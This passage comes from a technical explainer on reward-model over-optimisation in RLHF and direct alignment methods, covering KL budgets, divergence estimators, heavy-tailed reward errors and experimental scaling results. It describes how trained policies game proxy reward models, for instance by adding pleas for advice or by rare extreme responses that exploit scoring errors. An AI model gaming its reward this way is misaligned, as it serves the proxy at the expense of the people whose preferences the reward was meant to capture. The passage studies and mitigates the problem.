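The prompt's term cancels, and the usual Bradley–Terry loss becomes log(1 + e^(−m)). Two related methods use different losses: identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses (m − 1)², and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses max(0, 1 − m).

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested all three methods on policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven values of λ. Instead of a gold reward, they used the share of 256 held-out posts for which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

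This win rate first rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and got worse during the rest of a single pass. IPO over-optimised less than the other two methods and usually stayed closer to the reference policy. Plots for DPO and SLiC showed a similar pattern with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

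Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted the win rates well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic in K. But a quadratic in d, the form they used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as d increases, but don't show which formula is right. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so similar curves are hard to tell apart.

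*RePO* (2025) used the same formula but replaced the square root of the divergence with the average difference in implicit reward during training, and it also reports an accurate fit to GPT-4 win rates. The formula seems flexible enough to fit many single-peaked curves, which is another reason not to read too much into a good fit.

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues found that policy size had a strong effect on over-optimisation. At the same KL coefficient λ, the 1-billion-parameter policy reached much higher KL divergences than the 6.9-billion-parameter policy and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The larger policy was less prone to over-optimisation. In direct alignment methods such as DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues studied, the policy also defines the implicit reward, so a larger policy means a larger preference model. That may be why policy size matters in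 these methods but not in PPO, where the preference model is separate.

A policy trained this way has no fixed proxy to exploit, but the comparisons still don't determine how much probability it gives to unseen responses. Suppose half the labellers prefer A to B, the other half prefer B to A, and nobody judges C. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, a policy that gives each of them half the time has the lowest possible DPO loss, and so does one that gives C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

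The training loss therefore can't be used to locate the peak. Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate among policies of the same size. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) similarly reports that, for every starting model in its experiments, DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped significantly. Stopping at the lowest evaluation loss didn't select the best checkpoint.

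### Repeating the experiment with newer models

Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n part of the original design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They also approximated the tilted policy by reweighting these samples. They trained no policies, so their work doesn't test the PPO formula. They propose testing policy training and human preferences next.

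Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained creative-writing policies with the DPO loss on fresh responses from the current policy. The proxies were language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that compared two stories and picked the better one. Some answered immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model that answered immediately and was trained on Reddit votes on stories.

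Larger proxies generally produced policies that the gold judge rated higher. With proxies that answered at once, a 4-billion-parameter policy still improved when the proxy grew to 14 billion parameters. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies withstand more optimisation.

The results for policy size were different. With a 4-billion-parameter proxy that reasoned before giving a rating, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at about step 130. Larger policies may have exploited the proxy's weaknesses sooner. But these peaks are measured in training steps, while Gao and colleagues compared divergences, so the results don't directly conflict. With proxies that answered at once, larger policies reached higher ratings.

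Raychev and colleagues also recorded KL divergence, but only in smoothed form, and they don't claim to have found a safe threshold. Reducing the penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the highest gold rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo points, so the stronger penalties had probably kept the policy well short of its peak.

### When the gold model is wrong too

A gold model can share the proxy's errors, so a peak measured with it may be too optimistic. If both models overrate long answers, for example, a policy that writes ever longer ones will raise both scores, and the gold score will peak later than human approval.

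*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which used the same design, explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for any preference model to capture fully. But Gao and colleagues' largest proxy was half the size of their gold model. Both models used the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlations between preference models could make the results misleading.

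The gold model's own scores were sometimes a poor measure of quality. For the riddle about holes and water, best-of-30,000 sampling selected an answer describing a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than "A sponge".

Raychev and colleagues' results show how much the choice of judge can matter. Proxies that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories, yet the gold judge preferred the policy trained with proxies that answered at once in seven of eight comparisons. Like those proxies, the gold judge answered at once and came from the same model family, so it may have shared their preferences. A different, larger judge compared stories from two of these settings and chose those trained with the answer-at-once proxies in only 42 of 80 cases. That is too few comparisons to establish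 which proxies produce the better policy, and this judge also belonged to the same family.

A gold judge that is given two responses at a time can also miss faults that are obvious across many responses. In one setting studied by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy had the same opening line.

Human evaluations confirm that true quality rises and then falls. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that human evaluators preferred an ordinary PPO policy to its starting point after 79 steps but found a severe decline by step 158, although the proxy reward had kept rising. These two checkpoints show that a peak exists, but they are too few to fit α and β.

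Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, investigated which features a simulated judge needs to reproduce results from human feedback. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human labellers 65% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66%), but experiments with this judge gave qualitatively different results on over-optimisation from those with human feedback. The researchers then used 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts, and reversed 25% of the labels at random. This version reproduced the over-optimisation they saw with human feedback.

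Inconsistency in human labels seems to affect over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. They tried sampling labels according to the gold model's confidence, but kept the deterministic labels because the results were less noisy. Their values of α and β therefore describe preference models trained on unusually clean data. A developer who trains on human labels should fit new coefficients and have people judge a few checkpoints on both sides of the predicted peak.

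## Setting a divergence budget that the data can support

A fitted curve of gold reward locates the peak for one preference model trained on one set of comparisons. A developer who buys more comparisons needs to know how much further they can train the policy. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this. Aouad and colleagues propose one in which the largest achievable gain in true reward grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget in nats. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, which means adding only log 2 ≈ 0.7 nats each time M doubles.

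In best-of-n sampling, doubling the number of samples adds about 0.7 nats of divergence, so n can grow in proportion to M, the number of comparisons. If true quality peaks at 400 samples with 20,000 comparisons, a developer with 80,000 comparisons would expect the peak near 1,600 samples.

### Two limits on the gain

Aouad and colleagues derive the law from a simplified model of RLHF:

- There is a fixed pool of responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
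- Each response suits a given prompt with probability p.
- Labellers compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come.
- The reference policy picks a suitable response without any information about rewards. The trained policy can also use the results of the comparisons.

A divergence budget of K limits the gain to σ√(2K), the Gaussian bound derived earlier. The data also limit the gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best compared response that suits the prompt, and on average at most 2pM compared responses do.

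Let Z be the gain from that best response, or zero if none is better than average. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so for every positive t

E[exp(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2).

Jensen's inequality then gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·log(1 + 2pM))/σ. Combining the two limits gives

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

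The second limit depends only on how many responses the labellers compared, so it holds for noisy labels too.

To show that a policy can come close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and rank them by comparing every pair once. The policy then draws about e^K of the suitable ones at random and picks the best. Its gain has the same form as the bound, but with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). For a fixed p and a very large M, the two differ by a factor of at most √2. The gap is wider when p is small. At p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, the logarithms are 2.0 and 8.7, so the gains differ by a factor of about two.

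The probability p represents how well preferences carry over from one prompt to another, since a comparison helps with a new prompt only if the responses suit that prompt. The value of p has a large effect on the size of the budget, though Aouad and colleagues say it is not central to their analysis because it doesn't change how the gain grows with M.

| p | log(1 + 2pM) at M = 600 | At M = 300,000 |
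|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 nats | 13.3 nats |
| 0.01 | 2.6 nats | 8.7 nats |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 nats | 4.1 nats |

Aouad and colleagues do not estimate p for real data. A developer can therefore use their law to adjust a budget that already works, but not to choose the first one.

### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the law when they repeated Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiment. They trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from the gold model, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy on 128 new prompts. They fitted a + b·√log M to ten such peaks.

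With noise-free labels and best-of-n, the fit explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward (R² = 0.992) for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. Replacing best-of-n with the tilted policy barely changed these values. For the smallest proxy, a formula linear in M explained only 57% of the variation and one linear in √M explained 80%, so more data clearly has strongly diminishing returns.

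Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only 40%. Raising it by about another 40% would require squaring M, to 90 billion comparisons. These percentages apply to the gain only if it is proportional to √log M. The fits don't test this, because the constant a can take any value.

The results also don't establish that the square root is right. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). None of these differences was statistically significant. The two formulas are hard to distinguish because a straight line in log M reproduces 99.8% of the variation in √log M across ten dataset sizes spaced as these were. The square root did fit better for the larger proxies when the labels were noise-free. With noisy labels, which are closer to human ones,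 the test on the tilted policy did not distinguish the formulas for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy either.

The choice of formula matters more for extrapolation. If both formulas agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, going from 300,000 to 30 million would add 59% of the improvement seen between those two points under √log M, and 74% under log M.

The experiment also differs from the selection model in that Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Their curve shows the benefit of labelling responses to new prompts, and more labels on the same prompts might help less.

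Each response also appeared in only one comparison. In the selection model, such data could never raise the reward by more than 0.56σ, however large M was, because the only information about a winning response is that it beat one other. The continued growth must come from the proxies' ability to generalise between similar texts, which a model with independent rewards leaves out. The good fit is therefore better evidence that the law describes the empirical pattern than that its derivation is right.

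The fits describe the height of the peak but not the divergence at which it occurs, so the advice to let K grow like log M rests on the theory. The largest n, 8,192, corresponds to only 8.0 nats, so the experiment could not have located a peak at 13 nats, the divergence that the bound allows for the largest dataset when p is 1.

### A plateau where experiments show a fall

The theory also predicts that the gain in true quality levels off, rather than reversing, once divergence passes the data limit. This is because its proxy reward is the posterior mean, the average true reward of a response given all the comparisons. A policy that optimises this score earns, on average, exactly as much true reward as proxy reward.

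Gold rewards did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because real preference models are not posterior means. If the comparisons contain no information about a response, a posterior mean would give it an average score, but a trained preference model may score it far too highly. The warning that a budget above log(pM) risks over-optimisation therefore comes from experiments like these, not from the theorem. With a real preference model, the gold reward may peak well before the divergence reaches the data limit.

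A best-of-n budget can't be carried over to PPO. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and used no human labels, so how a PPO peak moves with M remains untested. After adding data, a developer can start from the old PPO budget and have people compare a few checkpoints slightly beyond it.

### Holding a run to its budget

The simplest way to restrain a run is to keep λ fixed, but the divergence still depends on how long training lasts. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same λ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences.

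For some experiments they therefore adjusted λ during training to reach a target divergence. At each update they computed the relative error

e = (K − K_target)/K_target,

limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied λ by 1 + 0.1·e. With a target of 10 nats, a measured divergence of 11 raises λ by 1%, and anything above 12 raises it by 2%. Doubling λ takes at least 35 updates. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for cheerful text.

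This slow response can cause overshooting. At the start of a run K is zero, so λ falls by 2% per update. If the policy takes 100 updates to reach the target, λ falls to 13% of its initial value in that time and then takes about as long to recover. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with an adaptive λ in which the reward began to drop midway, and attributes the drop to the policy having moved so far from the reference that the penalty outweighed the reward.

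An adaptive λ pushes the policy's divergence up to the target as well as holding it down. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, a ready-made version, a divergence below the target lowers the coefficient and lets the policy stray further. A developer who wants the target to act only as a ceiling should set a minimum for λ. Near the optimum, λ equals the proxy reward gained from one more nat of divergence, so if λ has fallen close to zero, additional divergence is adding almost no reward.

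The third method is to stop training, or keep an earlier checkpoint, when the divergence reaches the budget. This requires measuring the divergence often. If it grows with the square of the number of steps, as it roughly did in Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, 10% more steps add 21% more divergence.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

All three methods need an estimate of K, since adding up over all possible responses is impossible. The usual estimates start from text that the current policy has written. For each token, let q be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. There are three common estimates:

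- K1 = −log q, the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence
- K2 = (log q)²/2
- K3 = q − 1 − log q

Suppose the policy samples tokens A and B half the time each, while the reference policy samples A 25% of the time and B 75%.

| | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Token B | −0.41 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

The true divergence is 0.144 nats. K1 and K3 are correct on average, and K2 is slightly too high. K3 usually varies less than K1 from sample to sample, as it does here, so many developers prefer it.

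K3 can underestimate the divergence when the policy has moved far from the reference policy. Suppose the policy outputs token A 99.9% of the time and token B otherwise, while the reference policy outputs each equally often. The true divergence is 0.69 nats. A few hundred samples will probably not include B, in which case K1 gives 0.69 but K3 gives only 0.19, because most of K3's expected value comes from the rare samples of B, where it equals 493. K1 is therefore the safer measure for enforcing a large budget.

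Estimating the KL divergence K with K1 takes a reasonable number of responses. If scores are normally distributed, the log-ratio of a whole response under the tilted policy has a standard deviation of √(2K). When K is 10 nats, the standard deviation is 4.5 nats, so the standard error is 1.1 nats with 16 responses and 0.28 nats with 256.

The average can also hide large differences between prompts. A policy at 10 nats on average may be at 50 nats on a tenth of the prompts and below 6 on the rest, so computing K separately for each type of request is worthwhile.

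### Placing the penalty in the reward or the loss

The developer can subtract the estimate of K from the reward or add it to the training loss, and this choice changes what the penalty does even when the estimate is accurate. Changing the policy's parameters affects K by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy gives that response. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the change in frequency, while adding it to the loss captures only the change in log-ratio.

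The gradient of K1 itself averages to zero because probabilities always add up to one. K1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty, while K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found several open-source projects and papers that differentiate KL estimates in the loss.

K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO (a widely used alternative to PPO), does restrain the policy, but differently. For a single choice, its gradient is that of the divergence with the two policies swapped, KL(π_ref ‖ π). This mainly penalises dropping responses that the reference policy gives, not making rare responses common. Tang and Munos give the resulting optimum as

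π(y) = λ·π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. In the first section's three-response example, with λ = 2, this policy gives the bad response C 45% of the time, compared with 6% for the tilted policy. Its divergence is 1.38 nats instead of 0.08, and its mean true value is −0.19 instead of 0.43. The same λ can therefore mean a much weaker safeguard.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using four combinations and several values of λ.

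| Estimate and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best results |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every λ |
| K3 in the loss | Swapped divergence, token by token | Stable, with weaker results |

At λ = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by an average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science tests for the Qwen model. For the Llama model, the advantages were 16% and 4%. The same two combinations remained stable when training used responses from older versions of the policy, a common way to speed up large runs, although none of the four combinations gives the correct gradient in that setting. The rewards came from checking answers, so these experiments are evidence about stable training, not about over-optimising a preference model.

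The difference between a correct penalty and K3 in the loss is probably small when the policy stays close to the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with each method and got similar curves of reward against K. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting from a large divergence between the two. The correct gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while K3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. A developer with a large divergence budget should therefore put K1 in the reward, or at least track K1 separately from the penalty.

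### Long and short responses

Because divergence adds up over tokens, the same budget allows less change per token in longer text. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats applied to continuations of 24 tokens, or 0.42 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the same target would allow 0.01 nats per token. A change of style that adds 0.05 nats per token uses 2 nats in a 40-token summary and 50 nats in a 1,000-token answer.

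Picking the best of 8,192 distinct responses gives a divergence of about 8 nats, whatever their length. Reinforcement learning can change the probability of every token, which may be part of the reason it uses so much more divergence than best-of-n.

A penalty on the sum also affects response length, because a policy can reduce the penalty by writing less. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), a study of machine translation, removed the penalty and found that responses became shorter at first and then tended to grow. Most of the improvement in translation quality came before the growth. In the analysis of reasoning models in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), the penalty restrains a long passage much more than a one-token decision, because it grows with the number of tokens.

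Dividing the divergence by the number of tokens creates the opposite incentive, to pad responses. A policy that has used 10 nats in 40 tokens is at 0.25 nats per token. If it adds 60 tokens of filler that the reference policy would also have written, the figure drops to 0.10, although the first 40 tokens are unchanged. A developer should therefore keep the budget in nats per response, measure a new one when the typical length changes substantially, and plot K against length during the run.

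## Why over-optimisation persists under a KL penalty

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't correct the preference model's mistakes. Within that limit, the policy can still move towards responses that score well but that people dislike.

### Penalties in practice

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold reward much as early stopping would. They tested several values of λ with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy preference model of the same size. The penalised runs levelled off sooner than the unpenalised ones, and at a given divergence they had a measurably higher proxy reward but not a measurably higher gold reward.

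The gap between proxy and gold reward was always larger with the penalty, so Gao and colleagues set λ to zero in their other experiments. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Even without the penalty, PPO keeps each update close to a recent version of the policy, which slows the growth of K. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, but the researchers don't know why.

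Some KL penalties are too weak to have much effect. In Anthropic's 2022 runs, which used λ = 0.001, the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. A 0.1-point lead in preference model score corresponds to only a 52.5% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response.

### The penalty ignores the direction of change

For any two responses y and z, the tilted policy satisfies

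π_λ(y)/π_λ(z) = (π_ref(y)/π_ref(z))·exp((r(y) − r(z))/λ).

If the preference model wrongly scores y above z, the policy shifts from z towards y at every λ, though a larger λ makes the shift smaller.

True quality can still rise at first. Suppose that half of the reference policy's answers include a concrete example and that 1% end with a plea for advice, independently of each other. An example adds one point to true quality and a plea subtracts one, but the preference model adds one point for each.

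| λ | Answers with an example | Answers with a plea | Change in true quality | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 3% | +0.21 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 36% | +0.14 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | −0.49 | 5.25 |

A weak tilt mostly adds examples to answers, because answers with and without examples are both common. Once nearly every answer has an example, the policy can only raise its score further by adding pleas. None of these responses has an extreme score.

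This may also explain what Gao and colleagues found. The penalty discourages changes that don't affect the preference model's score, so the policy gains more proxy reward per nat of KL divergence. But the extra proxy reward can come from pleas as easily as from examples. The tilted policy has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence, but its true quality could be high or low.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the penalty a last resort because it restricts the policies that training can reach without correcting the faulty reward. Their experiments also show that no single divergence limit suits every algorithm. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy without a penalty and measured gold reward with a separate preference model. Gold reward peaked at 1.20 under PPO, at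 a divergence of 27 nats, and at 1.27 under GRPO, at 39 nats. A limit based on the PPO runs would have stopped GRPO before its peak.

### Rare extreme responses cost little

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses. If the policy behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time, the other 1% of its responses add only a hundredth of their own log-ratio to the divergence. The policy can therefore give a few responses that the reference policy almost never gives while barely increasing the divergence. If the preference model scores those responses highly enough, they improve the policy's objective even with a strong penalty.

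In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed. A score R is heavy-tailed if very high values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution (e^(ax)·P(R > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every a > 0). If such a distribution has a finite mean, then for any target score and any positive divergence limit, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

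The proof constructs this policy:

1. Choose a threshold t and a constant c. Multiply the probability of every response that scores above t by the same factor, so that these responses make up a share c/t of the output.
2. Each of them scores more than t, so together they raise the mean score by about c or more.
3. The divergence is roughly (c/t)·log((c/t)/P(R > t)). With a heavy tail, −log P(R > t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

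For example, let P(R > t) = 1/t² for every t above 1, and let c = 100. For the last column, suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, so its mean can change by at most √(2K).

| Threshold t | Share of output above t | K (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Largest possible change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.13 | 200 | 0.51 |
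| 1 million | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 200 | 0.06 |
| 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.00002 | 200 | 0.007 |

In the first row, responses that score above 10,000 rise from one in 100 million to one in 100. This adds at least 100 points to the mean score, and about 200 with this tail. In the lower rows the gain stays the same, even though the policy is almost identical to the reference policy and no better in true quality. No value of λ prevents this, because the penalised objective has no maximum when scores are heavy-tailed.

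Holding K at a fixed target may not help either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes a simplified policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. At the divergence limit, the policy can still raise its score with more extreme exploits if it lowers ordinary quality or exploits less often. Once the score is large, lowering ordinary quality reduces the reward less than exploiting less often does, so the researchers expect true quality to end up near its starting level.

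The problem can also arise without a KL penalty. Suppose a developer keeps only responses that score above a threshold, and the scoring errors are independent of true quality and have a much heavier tail. As the threshold rises, average true quality returns to the reference policy's level, because nearly all the highest scores are due to errors.

But a real run may never find these responses. A million samples from the reference policy would have about a 1% chance of including even one that scores above 10,000, and reinforcement learning can't reinforce a response it hasn't sampled. The researchers think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing during training.

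### Tails of real preference models

A real preference model can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because a limit on length leaves only finitely many responses, so the scores have a maximum. A few very large errors could still have much the same effect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* looked for such errors in two preference models that did reasonably well on RewardBench, Starling 7B-alpha and a model built on Pythia 1.4B.

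Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. The Pythia model's scores for random token strings also looked normal. Starling's scores for 30,000 random token strings were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but a trained policy is unlikely to write random tokens.

A sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal responses that occur once in 100 million, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring text with a method designed to find adversarial prompts. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's ordinary text. But Llama would almost never write that string, since its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and would gain only 0.026 points. Choosing high-scoring ordinary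 responses would gain far more at the same divergence.

The heavy-tail theorem therefore probably doesn't explain over-optimisation in ordinary RLHF. But the evidence covers only two preference models, both from 2024 or earlier, and a better search might find higher scores. Light-tailed scores also don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, although the researchers consider exceptions unlikely.

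A developer can remove the risk by limiting the range of the reward. If all scores for a prompt lie within a range of width B, the tilt can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(B/λ). For B = 10, this maximum is about 22,000 at λ = 1 but e²⁰⁰ at λ = 0.05, so the limit has little effect if λ is very small.

Limiting the range also doesn't correct a wrong ranking. In the first section's three-response example, the preference model gives the bad response C a score of 4. If the developer caps scores at 2, C's share at λ = 0.5 falls from 90% to 14%, and mean true value rises from −0.81 to 0.58. But at λ = 0.25, C's share is 58% even with the cap. A cap can also do harm where extreme outcomes matter. For instance, an agent that trades stocks would have no reason to avoid huge losses more than moderate ones if both received the same reward.

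### Light-tailed errors can still mislead

With light tails, a KL penalty works well if the preference model's errors are independent of true quality. Let the score be V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. The tilt then splits into two factors:

exp((V + X)/λ) = exp(V/λ)·exp(X/λ).

Because V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The policy reaches the same true quality as it would with a perfect preference model at the same λ, and the errors only add KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that true quality then rises without limit as λ approaches zero, provided that quality has no upper bound.

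In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward fell instead. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes the fall to errors that depend on true quality, but does not rule out that OpenAI's preference models had heavier tails than the public ones.

The paper also gives an example of misleading light-tailed errors. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. The preference model scores very good and very bad responses correctly, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of mediocre ones, whose quality is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality. The table shows what happens if a policy keeps only responses that score above a threshold.

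| Threshold | K (nats) | Average true quality | Perfect preference model, same K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.32 | 2.5 |

True quality starts at 0, rises and then falls, although the errors are unbiased and have light tails. Most responses with very high scores are mediocre ones that the preference model has overrated. (The paper gives zero as the limit for ever higher thresholds. The average actually climbs back towards 1, the top of the mediocre range, but never gets far above it.)

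### Responses that the data do not cover

A developer can estimate a preference model's typical error on the reference policy's responses, but the trained policy will give different ones. The extra error depends on the ratio w = π/π_ref. If the root-mean-square error is ε under the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average size of the error under the trained policy to

ε·√(1 + χ²), with χ² = E[(w − 1)²],

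where the expectation is over the reference policy's responses. This χ² is the chi-squared divergence. It depends on the ratio itself, whereas K depends on its logarithm, so it is much more sensitive to rare responses that become common.

Suppose a preference model overrates one group of responses by 100 points and makes no other errors. The reference policy gives a response from this group once in 100 million times, so the model's root-mean-square error is 0.01 points, and an ordinary test would almost certainly find no error. If training raises the group's share to 1%, the average error becomes one point. K is only 0.13 nats, but χ² is about 10,000, so the limit is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 point, which matches the actual error. The policies in the heavy-tail table also all have a χ² of about 10,000, even as K shrinks towards zero.

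Wang and colleagues use K to bound the average error. Their bound also depends on the average of exp(s·|error|) under the reference policy, for some positive s, and is useful only if that average is finite. The largest errors dominate this average, so ordinary samples don't give a reliable estimate of it.

These results suggest penalising χ² instead of K. If the developer subtracts (κ/2)·χ² from the expected reward, with κ as the penalty's weight, the best policy is

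π(y) = π_ref(y)·max(0, 1 + (r(y) − c)/κ),

where c makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier now grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. The next table compares the two penalties in the three-response example, at equal proxy reward.

| Mean proxy reward | Share of C, KL penalty | True value, KL penalty | Share of C, χ² penalty | True value, χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
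| 1.28 | 20% | 0.30 | 9% | 0.81 |
| 1.95 | 38% | 0.04 | 32% | 0.37 |
| 3.67 | 90% | −0.81 | 89% | −0.78 |

Under moderate optimisation, the χ² penalty leads to better policies than the KL penalty because it penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily. Under heavy optimisation, it is barely better than the KL penalty because the preference model still ranks C first.

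*Correlated Proxies* (2024) links χ² to the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward. Measure both in standard deviations on the reference policy's responses. The proxy reward is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Training can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², so

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))/ρ.

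If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, a policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward at χ² = 1 gains at least half a standard deviation of true reward. This holds for any error distribution, as long as both rewards have finite variance.

The guarantee is soon lost as the KL divergence K grows, because χ² is at least e^K − 1. At 10 nats, χ² is at least 22,000, so with a correlation of 0.8 the proxy reward would have to rise by about 89 standard deviations before the inequality guaranteed any improvement. If scores are also normally distributed, even the tilted policy has a guarantee only up to about 0.9 nats, and most RLHF runs go far beyond that. Large values of χ² are also hard to measure, because a few rare samples with very large probability ratios dominate the average.

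*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) trains a policy directly on comparisons, as DPO does, but with a χ² penalty. It proves a bound on how far this policy can fall short of a better one. The main terms of the bound grow with a coverage coefficient, which is large if the better policy often gives responses that are rare in the data. The guarantee is therefore strong only if the data contain plenty of responses like those of a good policy.

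Keeping a policy close to responses that the training data covers well can also prevent useful changes. Wang and colleagues tested behaviour-supported regularisation, which discourages responses outside the training distribution. Its gold reward peaked at 0.96, below both PPO and GRPO without a penalty. They were comparing it with their own method, so this is weak evidence that the approach performs poorly in general.

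### When a KL penalty helps

A KL penalty is good at preventing text that the reference policy would practically never write, such as the adversarial string that scored 2.24. A policy that always gave this string would gain about 2.6 points and have a divergence of 1,340 nats. At λ = 0.05 the penalty would be 67 points, easily enough to prevent this. At λ = 0.001 it would be only 1.3 points, less than the gain.

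Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without a KL penalty for three kinds of reward, using Qwen 2.5 models. In the first experiment, a preference model provided the reward, and GPT-4.1 nano judged how often the policy's answers beat reference answers. In the other two, the policy solved school mathematics problems. A small language model judged the answers in one, and a program checked them in the other.

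| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Preference model, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Preference model, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
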